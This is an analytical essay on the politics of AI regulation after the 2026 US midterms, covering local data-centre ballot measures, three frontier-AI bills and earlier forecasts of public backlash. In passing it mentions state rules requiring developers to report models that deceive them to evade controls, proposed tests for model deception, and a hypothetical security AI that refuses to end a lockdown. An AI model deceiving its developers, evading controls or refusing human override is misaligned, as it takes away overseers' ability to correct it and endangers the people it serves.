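Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but others gave it a larger role. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thought that anger over data centres had helped to shape key races. Reason's writer argued that voters worried about data centres mainly because they might raise electricity prices, and that this anger was feeding wider anger about the cost of living, the most common top concern in the NBC poll. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim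 and Ford (2026) similarly thought that AI had touched on issues that did determine votes, including corruption and a sense that government served the wealthy.

This is plausible, and a question about a single top issue would not detect it. Campaigns acted as though the subject mattered. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key races, and technology ranked sixth among Democrats' advertising topics by spending. But Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

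Election results are another check on public opinion about AI, but party explains them more simply. Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, opposed strict regulation and lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic, supported candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules. Gage names four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If voters had been choosing on AI, the Republicans it backed should have done better.

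Governments can regulate a technology that few voters treat as a priority, as the nuclear test ban showed, but legislators then risk little by delaying, and a small organised group can have unusual influence. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a warning about AI did not make people more willing to sign a petition, which suggests that concern about the technology itself is hard to turn into political pressure.

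### Why data centres became the target

Voters were far more decisive about data centres. On the same day, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, almost half of them in Ohio, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Reason counted 39 wins for opponents in a tally published the day after the vote.

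Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so a 98 per cent success rate does not represent the whole country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in national exit polls, large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. Those Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opposing a data centre nearby is also different from wanting none built, a distinction Americans also made about nuclear plants in the late 1970s.

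Voters can oppose a data centre more easily than AI itself, because a data centre stands in a particular town, uses that town's electricity and water, and needs permission from officials whom residents elect. AI models are not tied to a place, their harms are mostly predictions, and hundreds of millions of people find them useful. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and said that "nobody actually works" in them. Some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. When a moderator explained that data centres run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked well enough.

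The costs and benefits are also spread differently from those of most technology rules. A hypothetical data centre might add $10 a month to the electricity bills of 200,000 households and produce output worth $40 million a year to 200 million users around the world.

| | Total per year | Per person or household |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to local households | $24 million | $120 |
| Benefit to users | $40 million | 20 cents |

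The total benefit is larger, but each person's share is 20 cents, too little to bring anyone to a planning meeting. Rules for AI models usually need an entrepreneur in Wilson's sense, but a local moratorium gives a clear benefit to an identifiable group of neighbours, who can organise for themselves. They can also put the question on a ballot without persuading a congressional committee.

Some of the opposition came from feelings about AI more generally. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". This resembles Polanyi's complaint about undirected change. But it is one adviser's impression, and people would have opposed the buildings over electricity bills even if AI had been advancing slowly.

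Politicians noticed the opposition to data centres. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

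The local restrictions on data centres could affect AI more than the laws written to regulate it. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But the restrictions do not regulate how a company tests a model or what the model may do, and a developer can respond by building elsewhere.

### Three bills before Congress

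Within a month of the election, members of Congress had put forward stronger proposals for regulating frontier models than any before. The table is based on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three proposals in the table would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
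|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Republican support | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, applied before internal use as well as release |

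The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with the speed of progress. It would let the government limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or the resources companies use to develop them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

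The election probably did more to strengthen these bills than any recent change in opinion. None of them overrides stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly overridden them. Democrats expecting large majorities have less need to offer Republicans and the industry that concession, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Security concerns also matter, since the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's approach into law. Meanwhile, the White House continues to act without Congress. Its SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

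Passing any of the bills will require Republican votes. Democrats have 55 senators, so they need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. They also need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means at least 12 Republican senators and, with 256 Democrats in the House, 34 Republican representatives.

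## Forecasting the political response to rapid AI progress

Within two days of the November 2026 election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill regulating frontier models in the first months of 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports this prediction and a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton. Newton said that politicians debated social media for years after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful rules and left most regulation to judges and juries.

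Hashim's prediction can be checked soon. Other forecasts, some from as early as 2022, cover the whole course of AI policy, and there is now enough evidence to start checking them.

### Steadily stricter rules

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that recent events had already made society unlikely to ignore the danger of advanced AI until too late, contrary to what people worried about it often assumed. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety, and leading scientists had warned of human extinction, even though AI's economic effects were still tiny. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became a larger part of people's lives. He thought people plan ahead and often listen to experts, that they naturally care about AI safety, and that AI would improve "continuously and noticeably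 over years".

Barnett's most specific prediction was a 60 to 90 per cent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, for example, or use a second model as a lie detector. He worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he added that he could hardly name a technology that society clearly regulated too little, so he thought campaigning for more AI regulation would probably lead to too much. But most familiar technologies have had decades to accumulate rules. Americans at first drove cars without federal design standards and took medicines that nobody had tested for safety.

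Readers replied to Barnett's 2023 post in several ways:

- JWS, a pseudonymous commenter, broadly agreed. He thought many people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI had overlooked the likely response because they were libertarians who expected little of government.
- Some said governments had acted because AI safety researchers and campaigners had worked hard to persuade them, so the campaigning should continue. Another reader answered that China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before fears of extinction were widespread.
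- One reader expected mostly sensible rules with a huge gap for *open-source* models, which anyone can download and modify, and warned that the trend towards regulation might reverse.
- Another thought that little short of a complete halt would be enough, because nobody understood how the systems worked.

The warning about a reversal proved correct. Barnett's leading example was the Biden order, which Trump revoked less than fifteen months after the post, while AI was becoming more capable and more widely used. The federal government changed course again in 2026. State laws have moved some way towards Barnett's prediction about deception. Developers in California and New York must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to evade controls. This is a weaker requirement than testing for deception in advance, but Barnett's deadline is still eight years away.

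### A backlash that delays AI for decades

Trevor Klee forecast in a 2022 essay that regulation would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by decades. He wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent. Klee argued for 2 per cent. He expected a less advanced AI to cause a highly publicised mishap or a frightening military incident first, leading to regulation that would delay AGI as he believed Three Mile Island had delayed nuclear power.

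In one of Klee's scenarios, a school's automated security system refuses to end a lockdown during a shooting, and the public demands that people be able to override every AI system. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and American drug officials claim authority over all AI development. Klee thought China would follow, because its government would see AI as a threat to its control.

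He doubted that anyone could put exact probabilities on such events, but his estimate implies one. If 20 per cent is right for a world without a backlash, and *b* is the chance that a backlash delays AGI beyond 2043, then

0.20 × (1 − b) = 0.02, so b = 0.9.

Both the mishap and the long delay after it would have to be very likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance, *b* would be 0.64 and the estimate would fall only to about 7 per cent.

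The nuclear comparison is also weaker than Klee thought, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, mainly for financial reasons. By contrast, analysts expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027 even after the Democrats' victory, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

No AI accident on the scale Klee described had happened by December 2026, so events have not refuted him. But the harms that did reach the public, such as fake nude images and suicides linked to chatbots, led to laws that dealt narrowly with those harms. In each of his scenarios, the rule covers far more than the harm that prompted it. This happened after thalidomide, but it is not the usual result. The closest event to his military scenario was the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, which kept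 two models off the market for less than three weeks.

### Muddling along

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, argues that even if regulation did stop AI, the rest of society might carry on much as before. It responds to people who feared that a lasting halt would bring economic decline or require a worldwide police state. Barnett, for example, thought an indefinite halt would probably require such a state.

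The article's main example is again nuclear power. American rules made new plants uneconomic, but the economy kept growing through other industries. The rules also slowed nuclear research abroad, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts attributes this to innovation being concentrated in a few cities, which depend on skilled workers, investors and reliable laws. If regulation destroys such a centre, the work often does not move elsewhere, because copying a technology is much easier than inventing one. The article's other examples include research on deliberately altering the climate and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

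AI Impacts chose technologies whose progress had stopped, so these examples show that a halt is possible, but not that one is likely. AI Impacts acknowledges that most technologies face no such barrier and that effective bans take a concerted effort. Most of its evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years. One of its examples is a failure, in which the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them.

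AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make a halt both harder and easier. Researchers can work from almost anywhere and send a finished model abroad as software. But training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and only a few companies can make the most advanced hardware. Newton points out that companies can respond to a ban on data centres by building them in another state or country, "or even into space". The local bans of 2026 therefore fit the idea that regulation affects one place at a time, but there is little reason to expect them to stop the whole industry.

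### Wealth and the 2028 election

In his 2023 book *Techlash*, Tom Wheeler predicted that rapid innovation and highly concentrated wealth would together lead the public to demand oversight, as they had in the early twentieth century. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) applied the argument to AI and described a "common reform cycle" in which advocates promise benefits, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers typically respond with new rules.

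Demand for oversight has grown modestly since then, as Wheeler expected. The claim that policymakers typically respond is less convincing. Brookings cites cars, television and the internet as examples of the cycle, but Congress took decades to regulate car design and left most of the early internet alone.

Some evidence supports Wheeler's emphasis on wealth. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, richer respondents were more optimistic about AI and poorer ones were more concerned about its harms (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Trippenbach and colleagues think that many people see AI as part of an economic system that does not work for them. But poorer people may have more to lose if AI takes their jobs, so the pattern does not show that they resent the industry's wealth.

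In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), McGuire predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cited studies in which the capabilities of leading models had doubled about every four months. Eight more doublings by the election would make the best models about 250 times as capable. He expected voters to react once the disruption affected them personally. He thought the near-absence of federal regulation was politically unsustainable, but feared that delay would lead to a hasty law after a crisis, which would protect Americans poorly and damage the industry.

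AI would have to become far more salient for McGuire to be right. Gallup (2026) asked Americans every month from January to July to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The share naming the advancement of computers or technology was 1 per cent in April and below 0.5 per cent in every other month. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* expected 11.7 per cent to name AI or technology in January 2028, more than twenty times the July level. That would still put AI only about level with immigration, which 12 per cent named in July, and far behind poor government, which 28 per cent named.

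Strict regulation may not need so much public attention. When a reader of Barnett's post suggested forecasting what share of Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028, Barnett replied that a share below 10 per cent would not necessarily mean weak or badly designed rules. The nuclear test ban supports his point.

### Published probabilities for AI laws

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asked whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The pooled probability was 35 per cent in August 2025 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025), 25 per cent in November (*If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025) and 35 per cent again by June 2026 (Metaculus' page on mandatory evaluations for catastrophic risk).

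The table adds forecasts from Manifold, where people bet with play money, and from Polymarket and Kalshi, where they bet with real money. The Manifold figures come from *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. The Polymarket odds come from Miller (2026), *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, and the Kalshi odds come from ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*

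| Date of forecast | Event | Site | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | 82% |
| February 2026 | A licence needed to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | 49% |
| February 2026 | Rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035 | Manifold | 82% |
| May 2026 | A federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Manifold | 26% |
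| May 2026 | A federal AI safety bill becomes law by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 13% |
| June 2026 | A bill restricting AI becomes law by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | 17% |
| June 2026 | Mandatory evaluations for catastrophic risk before 2035 | Metaculus | 45% |

The forecasts for 2028 and 2029 are hard to reconcile. Manifold's users gave testing requirements an 82 per cent chance by 2028, but Metaculus's users gave mandatory safety checks only 35 per cent by a similar date, even after the security scare of spring 2026. The two questions may define a requirement differently, and people risk less when they bet with play money. The Kalshi price, though set with real money, may also be poorly informed, since people had traded only about $7,100 on the question. The low odds of a law in 2026 look reasonable, because Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by early December.

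Governments can restrict AI in ways that fall outside these questions' definitions. The export controls used against Anthropic, for example, would not count as a new bill. All of these forecasts predate the November election, which made legislation more likely.

### Progress that the public does not see

Barnett's forecast assumes that people will notice AI improving. Visible progress can differ from actual progress, partly because companies do not release everything they build. McGuire notes that leading American laboratories were withholding their most advanced models because they feared misuse, although no law required them to.

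Such delays hide more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *T* months, and the public sees each model *d* months after the laboratory has it, then

public capability = laboratory capability × 2^(−d/T).

Suppose the delay is eight months. With McGuire's doubling time of four months, the public's best model is a quarter as capable as the laboratory's. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would be a sixteenth as capable, so the gap would grow fourfold even if companies became no more secretive.

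Some progress is hard to see even when companies publish it. Few people can judge a new mathematical proof, and hardly anyone outside a laboratory can tell how much of its research AI now does. Everyday products can also improve without seeming new. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails may have been satisfied in 2023 and notice little difference now, although the chatbot can do far harder work. Trippenbach and colleagues add that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth, so a few impressive examples may not prepare them for what comes next.

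People also can't always judge the latest progress in AI from what they see. A data centre is visible from the road before it runs any model, and a companion chatbot can harm a child without using the newest technology.

Americans' concern about AI has been flat since 2023. That could mean they didn't notice much of the later progress, or that most people inclined to worry were already worried. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people what they think AI can do now and comparing their answers with AI systems' test results.

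Officials may know about AI progress that voters cannot see, especially if companies give them early access to new models. Governments could therefore respond to that progress without any change in public opinion.

### Three possible courses

The four explanations lead to different predictions depending on whether people notice progress and whether it visibly harms anyone.

| Explanation | Fast but hidden | Fast and visible, without harm | Fast, with a public disaster |
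|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Appetite for regulation stays flat, and law falls further behind | People want a slower pace before anything goes wrong; law comes years later | Appetite was already rising, so the disaster adds less |
| Visible harm | No change | Little change | Appetite jumps; law comes within a year or two, or not at all |
| Character of the risk | Existing dread persists, and may grow if people learn of the secrecy | Appetite is high where AI seems uncontrollable, lower where people choose to use it | The reaction is out of proportion to the damage, and a near miss may be enough |
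| Interests and institutions | Officials and companies settle the rules between themselves | Laws are narrow and cost the industry little | Law passes if a bill is ready and has organised support |

The events of April to June 2026 resemble the "fast but hidden" column, because security officials reacted to capabilities that most voters had never seen in use. Since 2022 as a whole, AI has mostly been fast and visible, with scattered harms but no disaster. The narrow laws of those years fit the explanation based on interests. Majorities want AI to advance more slowly, as the speed explanation predicts, but the share who want this did not clearly grow during 2026. In a survey experiment, giving people an earlier predicted date for the arrival of job-threatening AI had no detectable effect on what they wanted from government.

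Nothing has yet tested the last column for AI. A disaster would affect opinion only if people connected it with AI. The connection might be obvious after a robot injured a crowd, but not after a cyberattack that investigators could not trace. Congress is also better prepared than it was when Klee wrote. Three detailed proposals for frontier models have already been drafted, so legislators could respond to a disaster in 2027 much faster than they could have in 2022.

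### A worked example

The chain from visible change to law can be written as a product,

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is the chance that visible progress makes more people feel AI is speeding up, p₂ is the chance that this feeling raises demand for regulation, and p₃ is the chance that the demand produces a major federal AI law within two years. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. **All the numbers in this example are illustrative** and do not come from data.

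| Illustrative case | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No focusing event, ordinary opposition | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| No focusing event, strong organised opposition | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Focusing event, ordinary opposition | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Focusing event, strong organised opposition | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Even if each link is more likely than not to hold, the whole chain may still probably fail. Three links at 0.7 each, for example, give only 0.34. In the first case, if people were certain to notice that AI is speeding up, the result would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, whereas raising p₃ from 0.20 to 0.50 would increase it to 0.20. On these numbers, a forecaster would learn more from studying Congress than from another poll about the pace of AI.

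A forecaster does not know whether a focusing event will happen. If its chance over the two years is 30 per cent and opposition is ordinary, the overall probability is

0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.17.

A law could also pass without the chain, for instance because security officials want one. If that has an independent 15 per cent chance, the probability of a law by either route is 1 − (0.83 × 0.85), or about 0.29. The passage of such a law would therefore not prove that visible change caused it.

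A disaster might also make people want rules whether or not they thought AI was speeding up. The first link would then be unnecessary, and the third case would become 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. This is almost the same result as before, but the cause would be harm rather than speed.

### What new rules would target

A major AI law might do little about the dangers that worry frontier researchers most. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to see which would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst overall.

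The method ranks messages against one another, so an extinction message could come last and still persuade people. It also measures what people find compelling, not what they do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) also found that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Just before the 2026 U.S. midterms, 72 per cent of poll respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

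Rules that answer these worries would have very different effects on frontier models.

| What people worry about | A rule that might follow | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Children's use of chatbots | Age checks and limits on companion chatbots | Little |
| Jobs | Retraining or a tax on automation | Little, unless a tax slows investment |
| Data centres | Local moratoria | Some delay, or development elsewhere |
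| Cyberattacks | Testing of powerful models before release | Direct, if the tests are good |

Bettors expected a similar mismatch. In February 2026, bettors on Manifold's question *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 71 per cent chance that Congress would restrict deepfakes of real people by 3 January 2027, but only a 26 per cent chance that it would restrict models above a certain size or amount of computing. Few people had bet on the question, so the exact figures mean little.

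The worked example can include this mismatch as a fourth link, the chance that a major law puts binding limits on frontier models. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that this chance is 0.1 after a scandal about children and 0.7 after a cyberattack by a frontier model. If the chance of a major law is 0.38 after either event, the chance of binding limits is about 0.04 after the scandal and 0.27 after the cyberattack, so the kind of disaster would matter as much as whether one happened.

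Trippenbach and colleagues hope campaigns about jobs and children will build demand for broader safety measures. That could happen if the campaigns create lasting organisations or make the public pay more attention to AI. But legislators could also satisfy the campaigners with a law on children's chatbots and move on to other issues. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast shared the public's worries about human relationships and declining abilities, but would not have ranked them first and thought few people in the AI industry would.

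Vague public demand also leaves politicians some freedom to choose what to regulate. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her own bill is about evaluating frontier models, although few voters had named AI of any kind as the reason for their vote.
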